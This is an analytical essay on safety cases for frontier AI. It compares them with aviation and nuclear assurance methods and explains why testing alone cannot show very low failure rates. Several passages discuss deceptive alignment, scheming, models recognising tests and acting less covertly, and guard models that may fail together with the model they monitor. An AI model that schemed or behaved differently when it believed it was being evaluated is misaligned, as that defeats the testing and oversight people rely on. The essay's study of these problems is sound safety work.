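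But the older industries use standards and safety cases together. The car industry's international standard, ISO 26262, sets levels of rigour for safety-related parts, and Feakins and colleagues would also like equivalent standards for frontier AI. A standard can specify how good evidence has to be, and the safety case can explain why evidence of that quality is enough for a particular system. The objection works against a proposal to replace safety cases with standards. The critics quote only one word from Clymer and colleagues, which is too little to show that they proposed this.

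The charge about risk cases is weaker. The International AI Safety Report, an expert review chaired by Yoshua Bengio, has since cited Clymer and colleagues' recommendation of them. Feakins and colleagues cite the Nimrod Review to show that risk cases were meant to replace safety cases. But the risk case Haddon-Cave proposed in that review was largely a safety case under a new name, whereas Clymer and colleagues propose a separate document written by outsiders. We can infer very little about their proposal from the Ministry of Defence's rejection of Haddon-Cave's, and Feakins and colleagues do not give the ministry's reasons.

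They also say that the phrase "national security safety case" would surprise safety engineers. It comes from a 2025 paper by Alejandro Ortega of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. Historically, safety cases have dealt mainly with accidents, and security cases with attackers, who look for weak points and adapt when someone fixes them. This account of the history seems right, but the separation is hard to maintain for frontier AI. The cyber template is entirely about attackers, and the critics' own example includes a branch on stopping malicious users from obtaining weapons information.

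### When a flaw becomes a hazard

Writers on AI safety cases usually limit them to catastrophes, and Feakins and colleagues think this leaves it unclear when a flaw in a model counts as a hazardous event. Their example is goal misspecification, in which a system pursues something other than what its designers intended. They ask who decides when this becomes a hazardous event, and whether it requires billions of dollars in damage, a certain number of foreseeable deaths, or a system that is also superintelligent and scheming against people.

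The harm thresholds vary. Clymer and colleagues start at thousands of deaths. Buhl and colleagues define catastrophic risk by tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars, although their illustrative case uses a limit of 1,000 deaths. The template by Goemans and colleagues defines cyber risk to include property damage and interference with a person's fundamental rights. Two developers could therefore both claim to have shown that a model is safe and mean quite different things.

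The York team's own definition of a hazard answers part of their question, because a misspecified goal is a potential source of harm from the beginning, whatever it leads to. The threshold determines which harms the top-level claim covers, so a safety case that covers only catastrophes can be clear about hazards and still omit smaller harms, such as a model that flatters users and confirms their biases. The charge holds only for that omission and the question of who is entitled to make it. Feakins and colleagues left the questions about goal misspecification out of the version published in July.

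### Peer review

In an appendix to the March version, Feakins and colleagues list thirteen works on AI safety cases and remark that none has undergone formal peer review, probably because the field moves so fast. Two of the thirteen are company policies, from Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which journals wouldn't normally publish. For the other eleven, they cite preprints or web pages of the organisations concerned. This makes the remark plausible but doesn't prove it, since a journal or conference may review a paper after the preprint appears. Their own paper went from preprint to conference proceedings in four months. They describe the list as illustrative, so it isn't firm evidence about the rest of the literature.

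Peer review would probably have caught some of the faults the safety engineers describe, particularly the missing argument in the cyber template. It would not have tested whether any model is safe, because academic referees judge whether a method is new and sensible, and they have no access to the model and no say over its release.

### The critics' own safety case

Feakins and colleagues end with a safety argument of their own, drawn in GSN, with "goals" in place of claims. It covers two hazardous events. One is output that helps someone make CBRN weapons. The other is deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' aims during training while actually pursuing others. In outline, the argument runs as follows:

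- Top-level goal: the frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact in its operational context.
  - Strategy: argue over the hazardous events that the developer has identified.
    - Goal 1: the risk of deceptive alignment is sufficiently controlled.
      - Strategy: argue over the controls during development, at deployment and after deployment.
        - Lower goals: training made the model's stated reasoning a more faithful account of its actual reasoning; study of its internal workings showed when it knew that someone was testing it; another model's oversight limited deception; monitoring after release detects unfaithful reasoning.
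    - Goal 2: the capability for hazardous CBRN output is sufficiently controlled.
      - Strategy: argue over the same three stages.
        - Lower goals: steps before training limited what the model could produce; later training limited it further; written rules and oversight made it harder to trick the model; identity checks keep malicious users away from relevant content; monitoring after release detects dangerous output.

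This has advantages over the cyber template. A reader can see at once which precautions belong to which hazard, and would notice any stage that has none. The branch on weapons begins before training, so the developer has to explain what it did about the training data as well as how the finished model scored.

One weakness is that the critics' diagram stops at monitoring after release, although they say repeatedly that a safety case should continue until decommissioning. A retirement branch could cover copies of a withdrawn model, which may still exist on the company's servers or inside customers' products.

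The list of hazardous events ends in "etc.", and a marker on the diagram indicates a need for confidence that the list is complete and relevant. Like the mixer's side-claim that there is no third hazard, the claim that this list is complete lacks support. Both main goals use the word "sufficiently", but the argument doesn't include a definition of how much control would be sufficient. The diagram contains no defeaters, and it has two definitions of deceptive alignment, which the developer must choose between.

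Ten items of evidence are attached directly to the lowest goals, as in the branch of the cyber template that the critics object to, though these goals are much narrower. Eight of the items have an "X" in place of a result. For instance, filtering the training data reduces harmful output by "X%" compared with earlier models, and red-teamers need more than "X hours" to trick the model. The other two describe restrictions on access. Even the evidence for decisions made during development therefore consists largely of measurements of the model's behavior, so this approach differs less from existing AI safety cases than the comparison with aircraft suggests.

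Filling in the blanks would not complete the argument either, because most of the figures are relative. The York team cite a study by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which extra training reduced scheming from over 10 per cent to under 1 per cent, and say that the developer may accept what remains as residual risk. At a rate of 1 per cent, a model that faced a million situations in which it could scheme (an invented figure) would do so 10,000 times. Whether that is tolerable depends on what the model could achieve each time and how often someone would stop it, and the diagram has no step for either.

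Their worked example of residual risk has a similar gap. The developer notes that it cannot remove all weapons information from the training data, so it trains the model on human feedback and adds deliberative alignment, which teaches the model to reason about safety rules before answering. The person responsible then accepts the risk of a side effect, that training on human feedback has made the model more sycophantic. But nobody in the example estimates or accepts the remaining risk that someone gets help with a weapon, which is the risk the example was meant to address.

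The March version also has difficulty with risks that have no upper limit. Feakins and colleagues note that if a model had even a negligible chance of ending humanity, the severity would seem to be infinite. They suggest that the ALARP principle (as low as reasonably practicable) eases the problem, because it lets a developer stop adding precautions when more would cost grossly more than they are worth. But if the severity is infinite, any reduction in the risk is worth any finite cost, so the developer can never stop. The principle helps only if someone first puts a finite value on the loss.

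Feakins and colleagues present the diagram as an illustration and intend to develop it in later work, so none of this shows that a through-life safety case is impossible. Like Goemans and colleagues, they offer a proof of concept and leave the hardest parts to whoever writes a real case.

### Replies from the AI side

AISI had answered part of the criticism before it was published. When it announced its programme in 2024, it warned people not to expect that year's sketches to be high-confidence, and said they were meant to map uncertainties and open problems. It also said that capability tests were enough for the time being because existing models lacked the abilities needed for the worst outcomes, such as an irreversible loss of human control. For later models, it expected to need mathematical and conceptual arguments as well, and to show that a well-motivated red team had failed to break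 the safeguards.

The institute defended detailed sketches, even when the writers had to guess many of the details, because readers can find holes more easily in a detailed argument than in a general one. The complaint about novel cyberattacks supports this, since the critics could point to the missing step only because someone had drawn the diagram. But warning readers that confidence is low does not fully address the objection that the work is heading in the wrong direction. If developers learn from the sketches that a safety case begins with test scores, they will probably begin the finished cases there too.

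*Safety Cases: A Scalable Approach to Frontier AI Safety* (2025), by Benjamin Hilton and colleagues at the institute, went further. According to Feakins and colleagues, the paper includes steps taken during development in its risk assessment. It also lists open problems, including which notation to use, what the top-level claim should be and how far current training encourages deception. Feakins and colleagues find this discussion too brief. They object in particular to a separate "pretraining safety case", which they think would hide how early choices affect later ones. But a company must decide whether to start training when it has no model to test, and it needs some argument at that point. A separate document seems harmless if the later ones build on it.

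They also read Hilton and colleagues as implying that arguments based on a company's organisation and culture matter only for weak systems. They reply that a powerful and opaque system needs a safe organisation around it even more. This is a reasonable point, but it does not apply to the institute's work as a whole, because AISI had listed the AI company's organisation among the kinds of evidence it expected safety cases to use.

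Ewen Denney, Ganesh Pai and Habli, one of the York critics, had earlier proposed "dynamic safety cases", which engineers keep up to date while the system is in use. The AI literature already includes parts of this approach. Goemans and colleagues require a procedure for revising the case when the threats change, and Buhl and colleagues require a new case once the model has improved beyond a set margin. Such updates answer the complaint that the argument stops at release. They don't recover the reasons for development decisions that nobody wrote down, so the complaint about the development stage remains.

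Some AI safety researchers doubt that the fuller kind of safety case is worth pursuing. Ryan Greenblatt thinks AI companies are unlikely to be able, within about four years, to protect their models from theft and guard against scheming well enough to write one with high assurance. He also thinks they are unlikely to slow down voluntarily if they can't. His colleague Buck Shlegeris thinks researchers focus far too much on methods that companies would adopt only if they were willing to make serious sacrifices. Both objections concern what companies will do, and they apply more strongly to the York team's proposal than to the existing sketches, because keeping a record from design to retirement would cost more.

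Joshua Clymer is more hopeful, and has said he expects most of the benefit of safety cases to come from clearer thinking among researchers. Working on them made him consider failures too rare to appear in tests but common enough to happen in use, such as one copy of a model turning hostile and then persuading the other copies. He concluded that developers will probably need a variety of models that are unlikely to fail in the same way. The York team think safety arguments should inform design decisions in this way.

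Clymer does not expect companies to offer high assurance against extinction-level threats from vastly superhuman AI for at least five years. But he thinks more than 90 per cent confidence is possible if developers have a couple of years for careful research. The argument he sketches depends heavily on the system's history. Developers would start with an AI system that they have reason to trust on a limited range of tasks, let it build and vouch for a more capable one, and repeat this until they reached superintelligence. Tests of the final system alone could not establish the claim, because it depends on every earlier step. If there were twenty steps (again, an invented figure) with independent chances of failure, each would have to be about 99.5 per cent reliable for the whole chain to reach 90 per cent.

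## What aviation and nuclear engineers do before they argue for safety

In aviation and nuclear power, most of the safety work comes before the safety case. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby described that work to AI developers in November 2024, at a conference on frontier AI safety frameworks that AISI held in Berkeley. Their paper *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2024) divides the work into eight steps, the last of which is the argument that the system is safe. Their example is an aircraft's autopilot.

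### An autopilot, step by step

The engineers first describe the autopilot's environment. This includes the aircraft and how it responds to its controls, the weather, the pilots, and the sensors, along with how each sensor can fail and how often. They then write down what the autopilot must do in that environment, such as keep the aircraft within a certain distance of a chosen altitude. They don't yet say how it will do this.

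Engineers next carry out a hazard analysis, a systematic search for circumstances in which the autopilot could contribute to harm. For instance, it might push the aircraft's nose down without a command. The harm depends on the environment as well as the autopilot. At 35,000 feet, this may injure a few passengers who aren't wearing seat belts, while at 300 feet it may kill everyone on board.

The engineers therefore classify each failure by its effect, and the class determines how rare the failure must be. The table gives the scale from *AC 25.1309-1B*, the US Federal Aviation Administration's August 2024 guidance for makers of large aircraft. The autopilot examples are illustrations, and a manufacturer would have to justify the class of each failure for its own aircraft.

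| Class | Effect on people on board | Highest average probability per flight hour | Possible autopilot example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Some physical discomfort | 1 in 1,000 | The autopilot switches itself off in calm weather, with a clear warning |
| Major | Physical distress, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 | It switches itself off during a difficult approach, and the pilots' workload rises sharply |
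| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a small number of people | 1 in 10 million | It pushes the nose down at high altitude and throws passengers out of their seats |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion | It pushes the nose down too close to the ground for the pilots to recover |

According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, the overall objective is less than one accident caused by an aircraft's systems in 10 million flight hours. If a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, dividing the objective equally among them gives the figure for catastrophic failures, one per billion flight hours.

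In an invented example, 1,000 aircraft of one type each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, or 90 million hours in all. A failure condition exactly at the limit would have about a 9 per cent chance of occurring in that time. A hundred such conditions would together cause about nine accidents, which is as many as the overall objective allows. But this total covers only the conditions the engineers have listed. If they overlook a hazard, nobody sets a limit for it or checks whether the aircraft meets one.

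The FAA also requires, with narrow exceptions, that no single failure cause a catastrophe, however improbable. A designer might give the autopilot two computers that each fail once in 100,000 hours (again, an invented figure). On a one-hour flight, the chance that both fail is one in ten billion if the failures are independent. But if engineers can't show that a set of failures is independent, the FAA counts it as one failure. Two computers that run the same faulty program may fail together, so the second computer gives no protection against that fault.

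The engineers next write safety requirements to address the hazards. They might require two sensors to agree before the autopilot can push the nose down, and limit how far it can move the controls. They then check whether these requirements deal with every hazard. A new precaution can itself introduce a hazard, as when a fire suppression system goes off when there is no fire, so the engineers repeat the analysis until they find nothing more to change.

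Bloomfield and Rushby attribute "all modern aircraft failures" to faults in this check. Their example is the Boeing 737 MAX, which crashed twice, in 2018 and 2019, after an automatic system called MCAS pushed the nose down in response to a faulty sensor. Boeing had not dealt with how likely or how dangerous a fault in that one sensor was. Their claim about all failures is too strong if it includes accidents caused by pilots or mechanics, but Rushby made a narrower claim in 2015, that nobody had traced a serious airliner incident to faulty software, though some were traced to faulty requirements for the software.

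The engineers wait until this point to specify how the autopilot will work, build it, and verify that it meets the requirements. They verify it mostly with simple methods, such as code reviews and testing, though these are slow and expensive. Bloomfield and Rushby know of no accident to a modern aircraft caused by a failure at this step. In the safety case, the engineers then explain why all of this work is enough.

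### Integrity levels and STPA

A program that contains an error will fail in the same way whenever the same conditions arise, rather than wearing out like a pump, so it is hard to give it a failure rate. Engineers instead match the rigour of development to the severity of what could go wrong. Aviation grades software from level A, where an error could cause a catastrophe, to level E, where it would have no effect on safety, and only level A software must meet all 71 objectives of DO-178C. The industrial standard IEC 61508 has four such grades, called safety integrity levels. A high level indicates how carefully the engineers worked but does not measure how often the program will fail.

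Leveson objects that the usual hazard analysis tools treat an accident as a chain of causes and so leave out some of the most important ones. In her own method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), an analyst first names the losses to prevent, then draws the system as a set of controllers (people, computers or organisations) that give commands and receive feedback. For each command, the analyst asks when it would be dangerous to give it, withhold it, give it too early or too late, or apply it for too short or too long a time, and then looks for reasons a controller might do so. For example, an autopilot might command "nose down" near the ground because a sensor wrongly reports that the aircraft is climbing too steeply. The autopilot would be working as its designers specified, so a search for broken parts inside it would find nothing.

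### The nuclear counterpart

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) expects reactor operators to follow a similar sequence. Under its *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2014, revised in 2020), the operator lists the faults that could start an accident, such as a failed pump or an earthquake. The operator may exclude a plant fault from the most demanding analysis if it expects the fault to occur less than about once in 100,000 years. For natural hazards, the cut-off is once in 10,000 years. The operator must still show by other means that the risk from the excluded faults is low enough.

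For each fault that remains, the engineers work out what it could lead to. They must assume that one of the safety measures fails as well, that the worst permitted combination of equipment is out for maintenance, and that ordinary equipment does nothing to help. Even then, as far as is reasonably practicable, no radioactivity should escape. The results of this design basis analysis help decide the safety class of each piece of equipment and the standard to which the operator must build it.

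A second analysis estimates total risk from realistic probabilities, without the deliberate pessimism of the first. ONR expects a balanced design, in which no class of accident accounts for a disproportionate share of the risk, such as a tenth or more. The highest-hazard plants need a third analysis, which starts from the possibility that the other two are wrong or incomplete. Here engineers may not dismiss a scenario merely because it is very unlikely. They ask, for example, how they would contain molten fuel, whatever the chance of a meltdown.

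ONR also publishes the levels of risk that guide its inspectors, most recently in *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), a draft that went out for consultation in July. For any one person, a chance of death from a radiation accident above 1 in 10,000 a year counts as unacceptable, and below 1 in a million a year inspectors should not press for improvements. For all accidents at a site that could kill 100 or more people, the two levels are 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million a year. The Nuclear Industry Association's *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new safety rules* (2026) gives December 2026 as the expected date of the final version.

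The law requires companies to reduce risk "so far as is reasonably practicable" (the ALARP principle), and these levels have no legal force of their own. A company may refuse a precaution only if its cost is grossly out of proportion to the benefit. The owner of the bakery, for instance, could hardly refuse to spend £100 on a lock that keeps the mixer's lid shut until the hook stops, but might refuse to spend £50,000 on a robot to do the mixing. A company therefore cannot stop reducing a risk just because the risk is no longer unacceptable, and must explain why it has done no more. ONR calls this duty goal-based because the company chooses the precautions.

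### What is the system?

Bloomfield and Rushby used four questions to examine the safety frameworks that AI companies and governments had published by the end of 2024. What is the system, how good does it have to be, how does its criticality (how much depends on it not failing) affect its development, and how far should we trust it? They don't name the frameworks they examined, so their conclusions are hard to check in detail.

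A company's framework is about its models. Bloomfield and Rushby object that nobody can judge the safety of software apart from its setting, because the hazards are in the setting. The FAA certifies aircraft, engines and propellers, and considers autopilot software only as part of a particular aircraft. For a language model, the system would include the application built around it, the tools it can operate and the people who use it, most of whom have no training comparable to a pilot's. It would also include the mechanism that delivers updates. Bloomfield and Rushby mention the CrowdStrike crash of July 2024, when a faulty update to a security product disabled millions of computers, as an example of this more mundane kind of risk.

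They also question how companies chose the hazards in their frameworks. They think the commitments companies made at the Seoul summit of May 2024 concentrate on catastrophes that malicious users might cause with future models, and that nobody explained how the companies arrived at those cases. A reactor operator's list of faults comes with the cut-offs that ONR accepts, so a reader can see why a fault is missing. A reader of an AI framework usually can't tell whether the company considered a missing danger and rejected it or never thought of it.

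Bloomfield and Rushby would add less dramatic hazards that need no malicious user, such as unemployment caused by systems that are just good enough, or growing mistrust of institutions as mediocre information spreads. This complaint is partly about which harms matter most. A company could reasonably reply that its framework is for extreme risks and that it handles others elsewhere, but that would not answer the complaint about how it chose the extreme ones.

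### How good does it have to be?

Writers on AI safety cases have suggested a few figures, which vary widely. Clymer and colleagues gave a 0.1 per cent chance of catastrophe over a deployment as an example. If the deployment lasts a year, that is 100 times the level that ONR calls unacceptable for accidents that kill 100 or more people, and Clymer and colleagues mean catastrophes that kill at least thousands. Buhl and colleagues gave a far stricter example, which allows a 1 in 10 million chance a year of an event that kills 1,000 or more people. ONR's inspectors stop pressing for improvements at the same probability for accidents that kill 100 or more.

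Aviation's figure is harder to apply to language models because it is a rate per flight hour, for which they have no obvious equivalent. If developers counted replies instead, a model that gave a billion replies a day (an invented figure) and failed dangerously once in a billion would fail dangerously once a day on average. Bloomfield and Rushby argue more generally that a minor risk may become intolerable when a system repeats it on a vast scale.

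Safety engineers regard the tolerable level of risk as a social and political question, which depends on who bears the risk and who benefits. Britain's framework for judging tolerable risk grew out of a public inquiry into nuclear safety. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute argue that the first risk analyses for nuclear systems established thresholds that society came to accept, and that engineers still judge safety-critical and defence systems against them. No public process has set such thresholds for AI, so AI companies and safety organisations have set their own. Khlaaf and Myers West think an alleged arms race and speculation about existential risk have distorted these tolerances. They want foundation models (large general-purpose models) used in defence and other critical systems to meet the thresholds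 that already apply there.

This argument is strong where a threshold exists. If an operator used a language model to help control a reactor, the model's novelty would not justify accepting a higher risk of a meltdown. The argument is less helpful for a public chatbot, which has no established threshold to apply. Their argument also does not show that the figures in AI safety cases are always laxer than nuclear ones, as the illustration by Buhl and colleagues demonstrates.

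### What does criticality change?

Before anyone writes the autopilot's program, its engineers know that a nose-down command near the ground could be catastrophic. They can therefore choose a more cautious design and develop it to level A from the start. Bloomfield and Rushby stress that this is a different way of working, and that a developer cannot reach such low failure rates by trying harder with everyday methods.

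AI frameworks are somewhat like integrity levels, since they also tie precautions to severity. But a developer generally learns which threshold a model has crossed by testing it after much or all of its training, too late to change how that training was done. Some frameworks do call for precautions during development. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, for example, required safeguards at that stage once a model reached "Critical", the framework's highest level. Those safeguards mostly control what happens to a dangerous model. They don't require a more dependable way of building models, and it isn't clear that anyone yet knows of one.

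### How far should we trust it?

An assurance case should include a judgement of how safe the system is and of how likely that judgement is to be right. For example, an engineer who is 95 per cent confident that a failure will occur less than once in a billion hours should expect such estimates to be wrong one time in twenty. If either figure is too weak for the severity of the hazard, the engineers may have to change the design.

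Confidence in a system's safety usually comes from understanding how the system works. Nobody understands large language models that way, so developers have to rely on random testing, red-teaming and similar methods, which Bloomfield and Rushby say deliver "very low confidence". They contrast two ways to argue that a civil reactor will not explode like a bomb. One is to calculate that a core with plenty of fissile material is very unlikely to melt into a dangerous shape. The other, which they consider much stronger, is to design the core with too little fissile material for such an explosion. The inability argument for an AI model resembles the stronger one, since the developer also claims that the means of doing harm are missing. But an engineer can calculate how much fissile material is in the core, while the developer infers from the model's failure in tests that it lacks a skill.

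When engineers can't trust a component, they can surround it with others that they do trust. A guard is a simple program that checks what the main component does and blocks anything outside safe limits. The autopilot's guard, for example, might block any steep nose-down command near the ground. Bloomfield and Rushby found no mention of guards or of several independent layers of defence in the 2024 frameworks. The companies proposed to make a model safer by adjusting the model itself, for instance with fine-tuning. Bloomfield and Rushby compare this approach to the fox guarding the henhouse.

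The AI literature also contains this idea. The "control" arguments of Clymer and colleagues depend on restraints around a model that may not be trustworthy, and the York team's diagram includes oversight by a second model. However, a guard works best when checking a result is much easier than producing it. A program can compare a pitch command with the altitude, but deciding whether a page of chemistry would help someone make a weapon takes judgement. The guard will therefore probably be another learned model whose workings nobody understands either. If it is a copy of the model it monitors, or was trained on similar data, both may make the same mistake. The FAA's definition would count this as a single failure unless the developer could show that the two fail independently.

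Bloomfield and Rushby found one partial exception to their verdict, a 2024 proposal by David Dalrymple and colleagues called "guaranteed safe" AI. It combines a model of the world, a formal statement of what counts as safe, and a verifier that checks the AI system against both. This covers three of the eight steps. The missing steps include hazard analysis and the check that the safety requirements deal with every hazard, which Bloomfield and Rushby consider the hardest and most prone to failure. A verifier would have approved MCAS if the requirements it checked had not covered the faulty sensor.

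### Are safety cases common in aviation?

Buhl and colleagues write that safety cases are already common in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. This is true of British nuclear power, and British military aircraft also need safety cases, as the Nimrod did. But the claim is misleading about airliner certification. Autopilot makers do not normally have to give the FAA a structured argument that their product is safe. They show that it complies with the rules, usually by following guidance such as DO-178C. If they propose another method, they have to explain why it is good enough.

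The guidance may contain a safety argument that nobody wrote down. Michael Holloway of NASA reconstructed one for DO-178C, and Rushby did the same for its short section on reviewing the software's high-level requirements. Rushby took the section's underlying claim to be that these requirements match those for the whole system, with nothing missing and nothing extra. Two of the section's seven objectives support that claim directly. The other five puzzled him at first, but he concluded that some of them are there to raise confidence in the first two. For example, it helps if engineers can verify the requirements, because a review of vague ones would not mean much.

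The committee that wrote the guidance presumably reasoned in some such way, but a manufacturer can follow the guidance without knowing the argument. Airliner manufacturers mostly do without a written safety argument, so the safety record of airliners is weak evidence on whether written safety cases work. It is better evidence for the hazard analysis, cautious design and disciplined development that come before any written argument. This is a problem for anyone who cites aviation in support of AI safety cases.

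British nuclear practice is a better precedent, though the regulator has complaints about it. In June 2026, ONR's *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* announced guidance meant to restore safety cases to their "original purpose" as a practical tool for managing risk. Nuclear Engineering International's *UK reforms nuclear regulation* reports that the government has also published nine principles, drawn up with regulators and the industry, on how to apply ALARP and a related environmental test. AI developers who copied existing nuclear safety cases could also copy the complexity and duplication that the regulator now wants to remove.

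### A system with no fixed use

The most serious reply to Bloomfield and Rushby is that a general-purpose model has no fixed use. The autopilot's engineers can describe its environment because they know which aircraft will carry it. The developer of a language model doesn't know whether a customer will use it to write poems or to manage a hospital's drug orders. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that this makes the first five steps difficult for the developer, and that poor understanding of learned models makes the next two difficult.

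Bloomfield and Rushby propose that the company building an application analyse its hazards, while the model's developer makes general claims about the model that such companies can use. Aviation divides the work similarly for engines. An engine maker obtains a certificate for the engine, and the aircraft manufacturer must still show that the engine is safe as installed. Bloomfield and Rushby also want developers and governments to take a range of representative applications through all eight steps, to find out which assurance methods are useful.

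The objection is weaker for dangers that developers have already named. Goemans and colleagues describe an attacker with a certain level of skill, a method and a target, which engineers can analyse. STPA also doesn't need a failure rate for the model. An analyst could draw a diagram of a company's own chatbot, its users, its filters and the staff who can shut it down, and ask what would happen if a warning reached those staff too late. The objection is strongest for models whose weights anyone can download, because the developer may know nothing about the system the model ends up in.

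The FAA has faced a version of this problem with evacuation equipment. Evacuations differ so much that it could not define scenarios for calculating the probability that an escape slide or the emergency lighting fails when people need it. It therefore exempts such equipment from the probability rule and requires particular design features or reliability tests instead. A regulator could likewise require certain safeguards for general-purpose models without asking for a probability. But it would need some grounds for choosing them, and it would have far less experience of AI catastrophes to draw on than the FAA has of evacuations.

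Aviation's figures also leave out attackers. The FAA's definition of external events includes gusts, lightning and bird strikes but excludes sabotage. Attackers adapt, and if someone publishes a way around a model's safeguards, a rare event may become common within days, making the developer's estimate of its frequency worthless. For such risks, nuclear security is a closer comparison than aviation's rate of one in a billion. Nuclear engineers define a "design basis threat", an attacker with stated abilities whom the plant must withstand, much as Goemans and colleagues specify their attacker.

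### Where aviation's reliability comes from

In his book *Rational Accidents*, John Downer, a sociologist at the University of Bristol, argues that engineers cannot establish extremely low failure rates by testing and analysis, because no test lasts long enough and every analysis rests on assumptions that may be false. Airliners are nevertheless about as reliable as the rules demand. Downer attributes this to manufacturers changing their designs slowly, accumulating enormous numbers of flight hours, and investigating each accident to find the assumption that failed. Over several decades, they have removed faults that no analysis revealed. He thinks reactors cannot become reliable in this way, because there are few of them, their designs differ, and society cannot tolerate the accidents from which engineers would learn.

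If he is right, copying all eight steps would not give developers aviation's safety record. The engineers' own accounts partly support him. Bloomfield and Rushby say that extensive experience underlies their process, and Rushby wrote in 2015 that the relevance of this record becomes unclear for new kinds of system. The FAA calls a system "conventional" only if its function, technology and use closely resemble those of approved systems already in common use. A frontier model would fail all three criteria.

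Hazard analysis is still useful. Engineers could have identified the MCAS sensor as a hazard before any accident by asking what would happen if it failed. Downer's argument counts against the belief that following the process proves a failure rate of one in a billion.

AI companies accumulate experience quickly because millions of people use their models every day. But they replace those models every few months, and it is uncertain how much of what they learn about one applies to the next. Most of the failures they see are also frequent and minor. These may be a poor guide to the risk of a catastrophe, just as Wilkinson thought workplace injuries were a poor guide to the risk of an explosion.

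## How much confidence testing can give

Downer's claim that no test lasts long enough follows from how rarely critical systems must fail. Passing a long series of tests shows that a system seldom fails, but showing that it fails rarely enough would take longer than anyone can wait. This is one reason safety engineers object when a language model's safety case consists mostly of test scores.

### The number of tests

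Suppose a system fails with probability p each time someone uses it, and each use is independent of the others. The chance that it passes one test is 1 − p, and the chance that it passes n tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers who have seen no failures can claim with confidence C that the failure probability is below p if a system that failed with probability p would have had only a 1 − C chance of such a clean run. They therefore need enough tests to satisfy

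(1 − p)ⁿ = 1 − C

Taking logarithms gives n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p). When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

n ≈ −ln(1 − C) / p

To show with 95 per cent confidence that a system's probability of failure per use is below p, testers need about 3/p tests without a failure, because −ln(0.05) is about 3. For a limit of one failure in 10,000 uses, that is about 30,000 tests. The same formula works for hours of operation. Showing that a system meets aviation's limit for catastrophic failures, one in a billion per hour, would take about 3 billion hours without a failure, or some 340,000 years. Running a thousand copies side by side would still take more than 340 years.

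The dough mixer's switch worked 1,000 times without a failure, which supports an upper limit of about 3 failures per 1,000 openings. If the baker opens the lid 50 times a day (an invented figure), the switch could still fail about once a week.

If one test fails, the number of tests needed to support a failure-rate limit of 1 in 10,000 rises from 30,000 to about 47,000. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, write that the number becomes "astronomical" once there are failures. By this formula, that is an exaggeration, but engineers normally change a system after a dangerous failure and then have to restart the count.

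The software reliability specialists Littlewood and Strigini (1993) established the general result in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. They mention the kind of calculation above but prefer a Bayesian one, which starts from what an observer already believes and updates it with the test results. If the observer starts with no relevant knowledge, a system that has run for t hours without failing has an even chance of running for another t hours without failing. The observer must therefore watch a billion failure-free hours before there is an even chance of a billion more. They note that the two approaches generally agree to within a factor of ten, unless the observer starts with very strong beliefs.

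They also checked whether other kinds of evidence could close the gap. Finding and fixing faults helps less as testing goes on, because testers tend to find the frequent faults first. In one command and control system, total testing time rose almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the estimated average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. A good record with earlier products doesn't help much either. After n successes out of n, an observer who began with no opinion should put the chance of another success at (n + 1)/(n + 2). If a developer's last ten models all proved acceptably safe (again, an invented figure), that observer should still see a 1 in 12 chance that the next one is not, even if it closely resembles them.

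Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) and found that their message still held. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, but doubts about the test equipment, and about whether it recognises every failure, limit confidence in the results. They also denied having set a fixed limit on what tests can show, since the limit depends on the system and on what engineers can learn about it.

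### Where a language model breaks the assumptions

The formula holds only if the tests are a random sample of real use. For an autopilot, engineers can at least describe the flights it will make. Tests of a language model's dangerous skills use stand-ins, such as the capture-the-flag challenges in the cyber template, and nobody knows how closely these resemble a real attacker's work. Attackers also look for requests that work, so a request that appears once in a million messages from ordinary users may make up most of an attacker's messages. Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993 that the same program can be much more reliable for one user than for another, and that nobody could use tests in one setting to predict failures in another.

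The trials must also be independent. A developer might produce 30,000 test prompts by varying the wording of 100 templates. If all versions of a template succeed or fail together, the developer has in effect run 100 trials, which support a limit of about 3 in 100 instead of 1 in 10,000. The limit that a clean result supports also doubles if the program that grades the answers misses half of the dangerous ones.

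Test results remain valid only if the failure probability stays the same afterwards, but developers retrain their models, rewrite the hidden instructions and connect new tools. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that there is no limit to how much a bad repair can reduce a program's reliability. They thought engineers could regain confidence only by running the changed program for a long time without a failure caused by the repair. A developer that updates a model every month would never finish such a run. It could argue that the change was too small to matter, but it would need evidence.

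Testing also assumes that a system behaves the same way under test as in use. This is rarely in doubt with older machines. The dough mixer's switch works the same way whether an inspector or a baker lifts the lid, but a language model may behave differently when it recognises a test. In OpenAI and Apollo Research's 2025 study of scheming, models often wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being tested, and the researchers found evidence that recognising a test made them less likely to act covertly. The 2026 International AI Safety Report says that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use.

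More tests of the same kind do not solve this problem. If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, 3 million clean results are no better evidence of its behaviour in use than 30,000. The developer has to make the tests harder to recognise, or find out from the model's internal workings whether it has recognised them. Recognising a test doesn't prove that a model would otherwise behave badly, and a model's written reasoning may not reflect what drives its behaviour. But a safety case that relies on test scores needs an argument that they predict behaviour in use, and each report of test recognition is a reason to doubt that argument.

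### What understanding the design adds

Engineers do certify autopilots without testing them for 340,000 years, because they know a lot about the design before the tests begin. Bloomfield and Rushby explain how this knowledge reduces the amount of testing needed. If engineers have examined the requirements, design and code, and are 95 per cent confident that the system contains no faults, then after it runs for n hours without a failure they can expect it to run for about another 10n hours without one. Without that prior knowledge, the odds of it running for even another n hours without a failure would be only about even.

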